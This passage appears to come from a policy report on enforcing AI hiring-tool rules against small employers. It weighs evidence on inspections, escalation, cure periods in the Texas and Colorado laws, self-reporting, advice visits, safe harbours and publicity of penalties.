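Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, proposes moving firms into the watched group at random instead of waiting to catch them breaking the rules. The agency then makes no inspections in group 1. If it moved 5% of the firms in the example each year and released them after one clean inspection, about 9% would be complying at any time, and it would inspect about 4.5% of all firms a year. An AI agency could do this by telling randomly chosen deployers to expect an inspector. This would work only if the deployers believed it, and a similar letter to Norwegian importers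 had no detectable effect.

Friesen also proves that a watched group has no advantage if the agency wants every firm to comply all the time, because every firm must then find it worthwhile to comply while in group 1.

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 students, who repeatedly chose between paying to comply and risking a fine. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars and the expected fine in group 2 was 150. When a clean inspection usually led to release from group 2 (u = 0.9), the model predicts that everyone in the group complies, and students complied 63% of the time. When release was unlikely (u = 0.1), the model predicts that nobody complies, but students still complied 51% of the time. In group 1, where the model predicts constant violation, students violated about 90% of the time. The prospect of release therefore increased compliance, but by less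 than the model predicts. The students also knew the exact odds, which small deployers never do.

*Regulatory Dealing*, an economic paper, offers another possible reason for the compliance that puzzled Harrington. It suggests that an agency may tolerate some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. A firm with one hiring tool has very little to offer in such a deal, unlike a company with 30 sites.

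### What escalation did to air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air pollution rules roughly as Harrington described. A plant with especially serious or repeated violations becomes a "high priority violator". It then faces more inspections, higher fines and explicit deadlines, and leaves this status only after resolving every outstanding violation.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of this escalation. The 2018 working paper by Blundell and colleagues describes a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open and a pipeline leaked. The next year, the refinery was fined twice as much for a small release as it had been for similar releases in the past. It made two investments in pollution control and returned to normal status in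 2013.

The data cover 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industrial sectors from 2007 to 2013. The averages below include plants that paid no fine.

| Status of plant | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

These figures alone can't show that escalation works, since high priority violators may pay more simply because they pollute more. So Blundell and colleagues built a model in which a plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment. Investing is expensive but makes a return to compliance more likely. They inferred from the timing of actual investments how much plants want to avoid investment, fines and high priority status. In a simpler version of the model, the average plant wanted to avoid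 a quarter in high priority status as much as a $10,900 fine, not counting any fines actually imposed.

They then used the model to simulate what would happen if regular and high priority violators paid the same fines. If total fines stayed constant, pollution damages would rise by 164%. To keep damages constant, the EPA would have to raise total fines by 519%. According to the working paper, making fines rise more steeply would have had little long-run effect.

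The estimates depend on the model's assumption that plants look ahead and minimise their costs, which is more plausible for a refinery with environmental staff than for the owner of a 20-person firm. The EPA and its state partners also inspected these plants often. Even a compliant plant had roughly a 30% chance of at least one inspection a year, so it could expect somebody to notice a lapse. An AI regulator that escalated its fines as steeply but almost never made a first inspection should expect a much smaller effect.

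Shimshack and Ward's (2018) study of water pollution found that a sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators instead of frequent ones. Infrequent violators were no more sensitive to the threat, but regulators seldom had to carry it out against them. Suppose an agency threatens to fine every violation in two groups of 100 firms, and two firms in the first group and 40 in the second break the rules anyway. To carry out its threat, the agency must impose two fines in the first group and 40 in the second. Harsher treatment of repeat offenders can still be worthwhile, but an agency that promises never to fine anyone else gives up a threat it would seldom have to carry out.

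### Persuasion first

The behavioural argument comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's book. *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposed that agencies arrange their measures in an "enforcement pyramid", start at the bottom and move up only when a firm fails to cooperate. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, lists the levels as advice and persuasion, negotiation and settlement, warning letters and administrative penalties, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally loss of a licence. Businesses don't need a licence to use hiring software, so the top level for the 20-person firm would be an order to stop using it.

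Ayres and Braithwaite started from the idea that the same person can have several motives. The manager of the 20-person firm may want to save money, be treated fairly by officials and do right by applicants. An immediate fine appeals only to the first motive and may weaken the others. If the agency has offered help first, the manager is more likely to accept a later fine as deserved. The threat of that fine also gives a manager who cares only about money a reason to accept the help. Persuasion therefore depends on a credible threat of punishment, even if the agency rarely carries it out.

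Once a firm cooperates, the agency should forgive it and return to milder measures. In Harrington's model, however, the agency should do this more slowly, because few firms comply at any time if it removes them from the watched group too quickly.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian businesses how the competition and consumer regulator had behaved during investigations and how they had reacted. They found little evidence that the regulator matched its response to each firm's cooperation. Where it did, there was a little evidence of better behaviour but none of better attitudes. A gentler approach based on dialogue and repairing harm was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour.

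The same survey, reported in *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011), reached 999 large businesses in 2004 and 2005. Firms that saw the regulator as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. But only a minority saw the regulator that way, and a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more. Compliance could also improve a firm's view of the regulator, since a firm that complies has less reason to resent it. Because all the respondents were large, the survey is weak evidence about small-business owners who have never met an official.

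Inspectors may also find the approach hard to carry out. For *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) observed, interviewed and surveyed inspectors. They found that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases and that businesses tended to see them as more coercive than they meant to be. An inspector may mean a conversation about notices as friendly advice, but the owner of a small firm may remember it as a threat. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) suggests the pyramid stayed popular despite such problems partly because it gave inspectors a theoretical reason to use their own judgement.

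*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) collects several other objections. Starting at the bottom makes little sense when a violation could be catastrophic, or when the agency already knows that a group of firms ignores advice. Moving back down is difficult because a fine can damage the relationship that persuasion relies on. Competition or industry habits may influence a firm more than anything the agency does.

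Warnings also need to be backed by penalties. An earlier study of US water pollution by Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fines reduced violations sharply, while non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The study covered paper mills, which have been regulated for decades, so it doesn't rule out that warnings help firms that never knew the rules.

### Too few visits to escalate

The most serious problem for AI enforcement is that an enforcement pyramid requires repeated contact with the same firm. Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, argues that it suits large enterprises, which agencies can easily identify and visit repeatedly. Small and medium-sized firms are often hard to find and too numerous to visit often. If an agency picks 1% of firms at random each year, a firm will wait about 100 years on average for its first visit and another 100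 for its second, so the agency can't realistically base a penalty on how the firm responded to a warning.

Guaranteed follow-up visits would solve part of this problem. If an AI agency made 300 first visits and found violations at 54% of the firms, the rate Norwegian officials found among importers, it would have 162 firms to revisit, for a total of 462 inspections. Every firm it warned would know that inspectors were coming back. An agency that used all 462 inspections for first visits would find more violators, but its warnings would carry little threat.

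Some follow-ups don't need a visit. An official can check in a few minutes whether the careers page now has a notice, and can ask the firm for copies of the last ten explanations it gave rejected applicants. Human review is harder to check remotely, so the agency could reserve second visits for firms that had neglected it.

The agency can also use a shorter pyramid. For a small deployer, two steps are probably enough: a written warning with a deadline, then a fine if the firm misses it. The agency could immediately fine a firm that lied to the inspector or had clearly decided to ignore the law. Gunningham notes that advice helps firms that are willing to comply but can be disastrous with those that are not, and that letting lawbreakers go unpunished may discourage the firms that do comply. An inspector who sees a firm only once has to guess which kind it is, and whether the firm meets the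 deadline is better evidence of this than the owner's politeness.

### Cure periods in AI laws

Where the law sets a cure period, the agency must warn a firm about a violation and can't penalise the firm if it fixes the problem in time.

Texas included a cure period in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The attorney general must notify the firm and wait 60 days before suing. To avoid the lawsuit, the firm has to fix the violation, show how it did so and state in writing that it has made any policy changes needed to prevent another. If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation. The penalty for an incurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000. The act mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as using AI with the intent to discriminate, and requires little of a private employer that simply uses AI to score applicants.

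Colorado's 2024 act gave firms no general right to a warning. It did give them a defence if they discovered a violation themselves, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, fixed it, and were following a recognised framework for managing AI risks. This rewarded firms for looking for problems before the attorney general did, although a firm with 20 employees would have struggled to maintain such a framework.

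SB 26-189 replaced this with a right to cure that begins when the attorney general finds the violation. Until 1 January 2030, the attorney general must give a deployer 60 days to cure before suing, if a cure is possible. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, this right does not cover knowing or repeated violations, though a cure within 60 days may still reduce the penalty. The maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes.

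The law's exceptions depend on the words "repeated" and "knowing", which are both ambiguous. If the 20-person firm fails to send 149 explanations after filling one vacancy, it may have committed one violation or 149. If each missing explanation counts as a violation, the firm's violation is already "repeated" and it has no right to a warning. If "repeated" means breaking the law again after a warning, every firm gets one warning before a penalty. "Knowing" could mean that the owner knew the law, or only that the owner knew the firm was using the tool.

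The attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" does not fill this gap because, as Crenshaw points out for the US Chamber of Commerce, the office neither defined the phrase nor gave examples. The Chamber wants this policy written into the rules, along with a notice-and-cure mechanism under which "knowing" and "repeated" would refer to systemic or uncorrected problems rather than isolated errors. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two other organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

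The Chamber is right that firms need to know what counts as repeated. Its proposed definition would help a firm that forgot to send one explanation out of 149, which seems sensible. A firm that never sent any would have a systemic problem and might lose the right to cure. But if it started sending them as soon as the attorney general wrote, its lawyer could argue that the problem was no longer uncorrected. The final rule should say whether a firm that fixes a systemic problem at that point keeps the right to cure.

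A statement of priorities gives a careful owner little protection, but it lets the office sue a flagrant violator immediately, which is what Ayres and Braithwaite's critics want when a firm is plainly unwilling to cooperate. A binding right to a warning protects the careful owner better, but unless it has good exceptions, it also protects an owner who put off complying until a warning arrived.

### When the first violation is free

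In Harrington's model, a cure right sets the fine for a first violation (F₁) to zero, so an owner who cares only about money will spend nothing on compliance until a notice arrives. If the notice takes five years to arrive, a firm whose duties cost $10,000 a year will have saved $50,000 and will owe no penalty.

How much a guaranteed chance to cure weakens deterrence depends on the duty. The careers-page notice costs $100. With a 1% chance of detection and a $20,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $200, so the owner posts the notice. With a guaranteed chance to cure, the expected penalty is zero, so the owner doesn't bother. At this detection rate, the cure right doesn't affect whether the firm complies with the full $10,000 of annual duties, because its expected penalty is at most $2,000 even without that right. If detection rose to 10%, the maximum would be $20,000, and the cure right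 would start to matter for the expensive duties too.

Colorado's exception for knowing violations should in principle catch an owner who deliberately waits for a warning before complying, but the attorney general has to prove that the violation was knowing. If the attorney general succeeds in one case out of five, the expected penalty for skipping the $100 notice is 0.01 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $40, so skipping it is still cheaper.

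Lawmakers could limit the right to correct a violation before being penalized to firms that tried to comply. A firm whose notice left out a required detail would get 60 days to correct it, while a firm with no notice would face a penalty immediately. This restores the threat of a penalty for duties that are cheap to meet, where the threat can work even when inspections are rare. The limit is hard on owners who have never heard of the law, so it would be fairer to introduce it after the first year or two, once the agency has had time to tell firms about their duties.

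An end date has a similar effect. Colorado's right to cure applies only to lawsuits that the attorney general starts before 2030, so a firm that fails to give a required notice in late 2029 could be sued a few months later with no chance to fix the violation first. Three years is a reasonable period for firms to learn a new law, but the xAI lawsuit may take up part of that time before anyone receives a notice of violation.

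What counts as a cure also matters. If the 20-person firm only has to send explanations from now on, the 149 people it has already rejected get nothing. A stricter rule would make the firm send them explanations too and offer the human review they missed. That would help the applicants but do little to deter violations when detection is rare. Even if the late letters and reviews cost the firm $20,000, a 1% chance of having to provide them is an expected cost of only $200. Some violations may have no real cure, because the employer has already given the job to somebody else.

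After a firm has used its one chance to cure a violation, the agency has to check it again. Otherwise, the firm is not in Harrington's watched group. In the earlier example, a fine of about $3,900 kept the firm complying because it faced a 50% chance of inspection each year. If that chance falls back to 1%, no fine the firm could pay is large enough to deter it, and it can stop sending explanations as soon as the case closes.

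From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and the cure periods offered. The reports would be more useful if they also included how many firms the office rechecked after they had cured a violation, and how many of those were still complying.

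## Advice, self-reporting and cooperative inspection

A 60-day deadline helps the 20-person firm only if its owner can work out what to fix. Deadlines and fines influence owners who know a rule and are deciding whether to follow it. Many small firms break rules for other reasons, and explaining the rules may help them more than threatening them.

### Why small firms break rules

Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied about 80 pubs, takeaways and other caterers in England and Wales. They read each business's inspection record, interviewed the owner and checked the premises themselves, so they did not have to rely on the owner's account.

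About 62% of the owners lacked knowledge they needed to comply. About 42% did not understand hazard analysis, a legal duty to identify and control the steps at which food could become unsafe. Only about a fifth said money determined whether they complied. Lack of time was a problem for 54%, though Yapp and Fairman suspect this mostly reflected the low priority owners gave the rules. Just 16% had effective ways of managing food safety, such as regular staff meetings, and most of those had more than 50 staff.

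Owners and inspectors also meant different things by compliance. Inspectors expected a business to keep checking itself, while owners thought they had complied once they had done the jobs on the inspector's last list. Similarly, all the small hairdressers in a study published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, believed they complied, but formal compliance ranged from 19.5% to 61%. The 20-person firm could easily post a notice because an official told it to, then forget the notice when it changes software.

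Yapp and Fairman concluded that few if any of the caterers weighed the cost of complying against the risk of a penalty. Most lacked the knowledge and systems to comply. But 83% deliberately ignored some requirement because they distrusted the rules or the inspectors. One pub saw no point in replacing cracked floor tiles as instructed, since nobody prepared food on the floor. A bakery never fitted the fly screens an inspector had asked for, and nobody mentioned them at the next inspection.

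Yapp and Fairman attribute these refusals mainly to a poor grasp of food safety. Their evidence is that owners who had attended a seminar or received an advisory visit had met more of the requirements. That explanation is plausible, but keen owners are also more likely to go to seminars. The bakery also behaved as deterrence theory predicts when nobody follows up.

Research on Danish farmers gives more weight to motives. In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) found that awareness of the rules played a critical role in compliance, and that farmers' sense of duty and social pressure influenced it as much as calculation did. Telling people the rules is not enough by itself, however. In *Information, interesser og miljøregulering* (2002), the same researchers found that information helped farmers comply, but less strongly and directly than they had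 expected.

Baldock, James and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on small-firm compliance-related behaviour*, surveyed more than a thousand small British firms about workplace safety and concluded that inspections were the most important influence on improvements. This fits the evidence from the caterers, because those owners relied on the inspector to tell them what the law required. An inspection was their main source of advice as well as their main reason to act on it.

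Small deployers are probably even less aware of their duties than the caterers were, since some don't know that their software contains AI. Suppose 100 firms fail to send applicants a required notice. Sixty have never heard of the duty, 25 wrongly think it doesn't cover their tool, and 15 know about it and take the risk. A larger fine would mainly influence those 15. They would ignore advice, but good advice could help the other 85.

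### Advice visits and enforcement visits

Washington State's labour department sends inspectors to enforce safety rules and offers consultations to employers that want advice. Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003), in *Workplace health and safety regulations*, found that injury claims fell more at firms that had enforcement visits than at unvisited firms, but found no such benefit from consultations.

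The state has repeated the comparison almost every year. The latest results are in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025). The study covers businesses with one location and the equivalent of at least five full-time staff, so it includes many firms of about 20 people. It measures the change in each firm's rate of injury claims from the year of the visit to the year after, and adjusts for the firm's size and earlier claims.

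| Average change in claims rate | After inspection | After consultation | No visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workplaces, latest five studies | −21.8% | −21.3% | −1.2% |
| Fixed workplaces, all 21 studies since 1999 | −15.2% | −12.6% | −2.8% |
| Construction, transport and other changing sites, latest five studies | −6.8% | +13.8% | −3.1% |
| Construction, transport and other changing sites, all 21 studies | −9.4% | +1.0% | −3.1% |

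Advisory consultations now seem to work about as well as enforcement in fixed workplaces, but they seem to have achieved nothing at changing sites. The consultation results are much less certain than the inspection results because the latest sample included only 101 firms with consultations, compared with 427 with inspections. An office that uses an AI hiring tool is more like a fixed workplace than a building site, but it has none of the physical hazards that these visits address.

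The larger difficulty is that the columns cover different kinds of firms. Employers usually request consultations themselves, and an owner who asks for safety advice probably cares about safety and might have improved anyway. Inspections are biased in a different way. About two-thirds of those in the latest sample were unplanned, and events such as complaints and serious injuries prompt most of these. A workplace where somebody went to hospital this year will probably have fewer claims next year, whatever the inspector does. Planned inspections are less affected by this problem, and a similar fall of 22.7% followed them in fixed workplaces. This suggests that much of the effect of inspections is real, but there is no equivalent check for consultations.

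An AI agency could overrate its help desk if the firms that call it were already more likely to comply. Suppose 80% of callers comply a year later, compared with 50% of the firms the agency inspects. If 70% of the callers and 20% of the inspected firms complied at the start, compliance rose by 10 percentage points among callers and 30 among inspected firms. If more firms ask for advisory visits than the agency can make, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare the firms it visited with those it didn't.

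A review of 43 workplace safety studies found less support for advice (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, 2016; summarised in the Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries*, 2015). It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties don't. It found no evidence that consultations had an effect, though Tompa, the lead author, said that more comprehensive consultations needed further research.

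The review covered research only up to 2013, and Washington's results for consultations have improved since then. In fixed workplaces, claims fell by an average of 4.9% after consultations between 1999 and 2008 and by 18.9% from 2011 onwards. Foley also found that, over the latest five studies, claims fell by an average of 15.5% after inspections without a citation, the formal notice of a violation, and by 24.7% after inspections with one. Penalties seem to add to the effect of a visit, but the visit may also do some good without them.

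Agencies can use both advice and penalties. A review by Schubert and colleagues describes a US study in which inspections combined with consultations were associated with a larger fall in workplace deaths than inspections alone. In two other studies, employers introduced more safety measures when managers had an advice session after the inspection. In another study from the same review, repeat violations became more common after inspections at firms with up to 20 employees and less common at firms with 250 or more. A small firm may fix what the inspector pointed out but later repeat the violation because nobody on its staff is responsible for preventing it.

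Advice takes staff time. Of four neighbouring councils in the English West Midlands, three inspected food businesses unannounced, gave each a hygiene rating and then offered advice. The fourth booked its visits, helped owners fix problems and rated them only after they had had a chance to act. Over the ten years to 2018, hygiene scores improved most in the fourth council's area, though perhaps half of its lead is explained by its worse starting position. Each of its officers completed about 104 inspections in 2016–17, compared with 127 to 265 per officer in the other councils.

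For a new AI law, this evidence supports giving advice during inspections rather than replacing inspections with advice. The inspector who finds that the 20-person firm sends no explanations could show the manager how to write one, leave a written order and check later that the firm obeyed it. An agency that offered only voluntary consultations would mostly meet owners who already wanted to comply.

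### Reporting one's own violations

An agency can also ask firms to find their own violations. In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that a lower fine for firms that report themselves can let an agency do fewer inspections without weakening deterrence.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule, and the agency inspects 10% of firms at random and fines violators $10,000. Each violator's expected fine is $1,000. The agency then offers a reduced fine of $990 to any firm that reports itself. Reporting saves each violator $10 on average, so all 200 report. The agency now inspects only 10% of the other 800 firms, which takes 80 inspections instead of 100. Breaking the rule still costs about $1,000, so few additional firms will break it. The agency collects $198,000 from the 200 reduced fines, nearly as much as the $200,000 it would have collected from 20 fines of $10,000.

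The fine for a self-reported violation generally has to be just below the expected penalty for not reporting it. If the fine is higher, deployers have no financial reason to report, and if it is much lower, breaking the rule becomes cheaper.

With AI rules, the chance of detection may be so small that the reduced fine would have to be close to zero to attract self-reports. At a 1% chance of detection, a $20,000 penalty has an expected cost of $200. If the agency halved the penalty for firms that came forward, a firm that reported itself would pay $10,000 to avoid an expected cost of $200. It would also have to fix the violation. If that costs $10,000 a year, a firm that broke the rule to save money won't report it even if the agency waives the fine. The firms that do report will mostly be ones that made a mistake and were going to correct it anyway.

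Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived or sharply reduced the punitive part of a fine for facilities that discover a violation, disclose it promptly and correct it. In 2011 Michael Toffel and Jodi Short compared industrial facilities that had used the policy with similar ones that had not. The disclosing facilities later complied better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Regulators also inspected them less often, which the improvement seems to justify. The comparison can't fully rule out that managers who disclosed were already determined to improve.

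Short and Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Self-reporting therefore seems to depend on inspections and can't replace them. It also suits large facilities with environmental staff much better than small firms like the hairdressers, who all believed they were following the rules and so saw nothing to report.

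Looking for violations can also be risky for a firm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a firm that monitors its AI carefully collects evidence that a regulator can use against it, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. A lower penalty for self-reporting offsets some of that risk. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, tells organisations that it will take self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond to a breach. The promise would be more persuasive to a small firm if it specified how much lower the penalty would be.

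### Self-certification

Massachusetts found a way to get reports from owners who don't know the rules. In the late 1990s, its Environmental Results Program replaced individual permits for dry cleaners, photo processors and printers with a yearly self-certification. The state sent each business a plain-language workbook on its duties and a form with specific questions about its equipment and waste, which the owner had to answer and sign. A business that was breaking a rule had to submit a plan with a date for fixing the problem. Inspectors visited a random sample of businesses to check the answers and measure how well each trade was following the rules.

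Owners learned their duties by answering the form's questions, and contacting whole trades helped the state find shops it hadn't known about. The state reported better environmental performance after certification began, but it compared the same trades before and after, so other changes, such as cleaner machines reaching the market, may explain part of the improvement.

Dry cleaners are a good comparison for small deployers because they are numerous, small and alike. Firms that score job applicants with software also use it in similar ways, even across industries. They could report on a form whether the software ranks applicants, whether everyone rejected receives an explanation within 30 days, and when a manager last overruled a score. The agency would still need a list of firms to send the form to, which would be harder to compile than a list of dry cleaners because business directories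 don't show which firms use hiring software.

Some of the answers will be wrong, as Telle found with the Norwegian importers' self-audits. Suppose 10,000 deployers certify, 5,400 are breaking a rule and only 3,000 admit it. The other 2,400 violators are among the 7,000 firms that reported no violation. If the agency visits 200 of those 7,000 at random, it should find violations at about 69. That is enough to show that the forms are unreliable and roughly how unreliable they are. The agency could also fine firms that had lied, as long as its questions were clear enough for an honest owner to answer correctly.

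### Declarations with a scoring penalty

A firm can also distort its answers without telling an obvious lie. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a penalty for this. In the paper's model, a deployer declares the mix of tasks it uses an AI system for, and an auditor tests the system on that mix.

Suppose a hiring tool misjudges 2% of applicants for office jobs and 10% of applicants for warehouse jobs, and the deployer receives equal numbers of each. The true error rate is 6%. If the deployer declares that 90% of its applicants want office jobs and the auditor tests the tool on that mix, the expected error rate in the audit is 2.8%.

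The agency later compares the declaration with the deployer's actual applicants. It charges a penalty that rises with the squared difference between the declared and actual shares. Here each share is wrong by 0.4, so the squares add up to

0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32

The agency multiplies this by a dollar amount, λ, that it sets in advance. If λ is $100,000, the false declaration costs $32,000 more than a true one. A deployer that gains $10,000 from passing the audit would not make the false declaration.

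deVadoss proves a limit on how much a deployer can profitably hide. If V is the gain from passing, C is the number of task types, and p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest error rates, the true error rate exceeds the declared one by at most

½ × (p_max − p_min) × √(CV/λ)

In the example, this is 1.8 percentage points, and raising λ to $400,000 halves it to 0.9. No finite penalty makes the deployer completely honest, because small lies cost little. An error of 0.01 in each share adds only $20 to the penalty.

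Under the formula as written, honest deployers also pay. If jobs are split evenly between two kinds, a truthful declaration has an expected score of 0.5, so the deployer would owe about $50,000. The agency could refund the part of the charge that the declaration can't affect without changing the incentive. It would certainly have to do so for a firm with $200,000 in assets.

The results come from proofs and simulations that involved no real AI system or deployer. The agency also needs records of how each deployer uses its system, which deVadoss expects cloud providers and other platforms to supply. In the model, each deployer knows its own mix of tasks and chooses the most profitable declaration, which describes a large lender better than a firm that hasn't counted its applicants. For most small deployers, a few clear questions and some random visits would be more practical.

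### Help desks, templates and sandboxes

Governments offer or plan several kinds of help with AI rules. The European Commission, for example, runs a service desk that answers questions about the AI Act. A help desk is cheap, but it serves only people who know they have a question, and the Danish and English studies suggest that many owners don't. Some of those who do may be afraid to contact an agency that can fine them. Agencies could reduce that fear by accepting anonymous questions or by promising not to pass callers' names to inspectors.

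Templates help deterrence by reducing the cost of complying, just as raising the expected penalty would. Suppose free forms and standard letters cut the 20-person firm's annual cost from $10,000 to $4,000. The detection probability needed to deter a firm with $200,000 in assets then falls from 5% to 2%. That is a large gain for a one-off expense, although an agency with few inspectors may still be unable to reach 2%.

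Templates work best for duties that a document can fulfil, such as a notice on the careers page. They work less well for human review, because a manager can fill in the review form without reading the application. English councils had this problem with hazard analysis. They gave caterers checklists, seminars and individual guidance, but Yapp and Fairman found that owners then regarded the resulting plan as the inspector's, not their own. About a quarter of all the caterers had a written plan, and only half of those had ever reviewed it.

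Existing AI checklists may not suit small firms either. Finch and Butt (2025), in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)*, reviewed 41 documents on AI rules, standards and voluntary frameworks. They found that the main frameworks are hard to use for organisations with few resources, and leave gaps in what an outsider could enforce or audit. They call for lighter tools that produce records an auditor can check, but did not test whether such tools would improve compliance.

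Simplifying the duty may help more than any template. The Institute for Work & Health reports that new workplace safety rules generally had no measurable effect on injuries, but that smoking bans clearly reduced exposure to smoke. Tompa suggests that the bans worked because they were clear and anyone could see whether a workplace complied. "Tell every applicant that software scores them" has both qualities, unlike "Assign competent human oversight."

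Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI systems under an agency's supervision, are less relevant to most deployers. They were also slow to appear. Only Spain had one ready by May 2025, according to *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (Toffaletti, 2025), written on behalf of a trade association for small digital companies. The EU's Act gives small firms priority access and protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the agency's guidance in good faith. This is valuable to a start-up that builds hiring software, but a 20-person firm that pays a monthly fee for finished software has little to test. A sandbox with room for a few dozen projects also could not take hundreds of thousands of deployers. It could still help them if the agency used what it learned to write better instructions for everyone.

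### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties if the firm follows a particular standard or piece of guidance. The owner no longer has to guess what an agency will consider "competent" oversight, and the inspector has something definite to check.

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems built to official European standards are presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. This helps developers, but deployers have no equivalent for their own duties. Texas offers a defence much like the one in Colorado's 2024 act. It is available to firms that discover a violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. It has the same drawback as Colorado's for firms without a risk manager.

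A safe harbour also depends on the standard being finished. Toffaletti counted only 15 published standards in October 2025 out of the 45 needed for the AI Act, and argued that high-risk duties for small firms should not start until six months after the standards, guidance and sandboxes were in place. The EU has since postponed the main high-risk duties. Tying the start date to the standards would have spared firms from guessing how to comply, but applicants would have had to wait for their rights until the slowest standards committee finished.

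The main objection to safe harbours is that they can weaken the duty itself. Reed and colleagues argue this about UK data protection and financial regulation, where in theory firms must achieve certain outcomes and the reason for a failure is irrelevant. In practice, regulators publish guidance and often indicate that a firm that follows it but still fails will only have to put things right for the future. This reduces the strict duty to one of "due diligence", which is more demanding than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation. The argument comes from a project funded by Microsoft and is based on regulators' published policies, not on measurements of how firms behave.

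Suppose the 20-person firm must send 149 explanations, and official guidance recommends an automatic email system with a monthly check. The firm follows the guidance, but the system fails and 20 applicants receive no explanation. If the agency treats the guidance as a safe harbour, it tells the firm to repair the system and takes no further action. The agency is then enforcing a duty to have a sensible system for explaining rejections, although the law requires the firm to explain every one.

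This seems a reasonable standard for a small firm that tried to comply. It would change little in much of the EU's Act because, as Reed and colleagues note, most duties for deployers of high-risk systems already concern care and organisation. One exception is the absolute duty to suspend a system when the deployer has reason to think it poses a risk. A safe harbour from that duty could let a firm that had filled in the right forms keep using a tool it knew was faulty.

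An agency could limit the damage by making the safe harbour cancel the fine but not the duty to correct past mistakes. The firm with the faulty email system would then pay no fine but would still have to provide the 20 missing explanations.

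## Publicity and warning letters to firms never inspected

The 20-person firm will probably never meet an inspector or call a help desk. It may still start sending notices if its owner reads that a similar employer was fined, or opens a letter warning that the agency plans to check firms like it. Publicity and warning letters both cost far less per firm than an inspection.

### Press releases about large penalties

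In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this rule to measure how publicity about one employer affects others. According to a 2017 draft of the paper, the average inspection led to about $4,600 in penalties, and only about 1% of inspections reached the cutoff.

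After inspecting a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, for example, OSHA announced $73,275 in penalties and described missing guardrails and unsafe wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. OSHA never published the cutoff, so employers could learn about the new risk of bad publicity only from stories like this one.

OSHA was more likely to publicise penalties above a cutoff of about $40,000, but employers just above and just below it were probably much alike. Johnson counted the violations inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of each employer. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near employers just above the cutoff than near those just below it.

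This understates the effect of a release, because OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing the first number by the second gives the effect of the release itself:

0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Without a release, inspectors found an average of 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. The standard error in Johnson's *Online Appendix* implies that the true effect could be from 0.4 to 2.9 violations. The evidence that releases reduced violations is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a fall as large as 73%.

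The effect was smaller over a wider area, at about 30% for all workplaces in the sector within 50 km. It had not faded by the third year. The 2017 draft found no effect on other sectors at any distance. It also found 47% fewer inspections triggered by deaths or serious accidents near employers just above the cutoff, so the improvement went beyond paperwork.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The number is large because a release reaches many workplaces. Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, report that workplaces within 50 km improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. At that rate, the improvement across about 280 workplaces would match that from 210 inspections. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 km and estimated that a release was equivalent to at least 40 inspections.

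An agency can't replace inspections with press releases, because each release depends on an inspection that found something serious. The fiftieth release in a town may also have less effect than the first.

### Why other employers reacted

Employers might have improved because they expected more inspections or because they feared bad publicity themselves. Johnson's evidence favours the second explanation. The violations described in the stories fell by the same amount as all others. If managers had read the stories as a guide to what OSHA was looking for, they would mainly have fixed the violations described.

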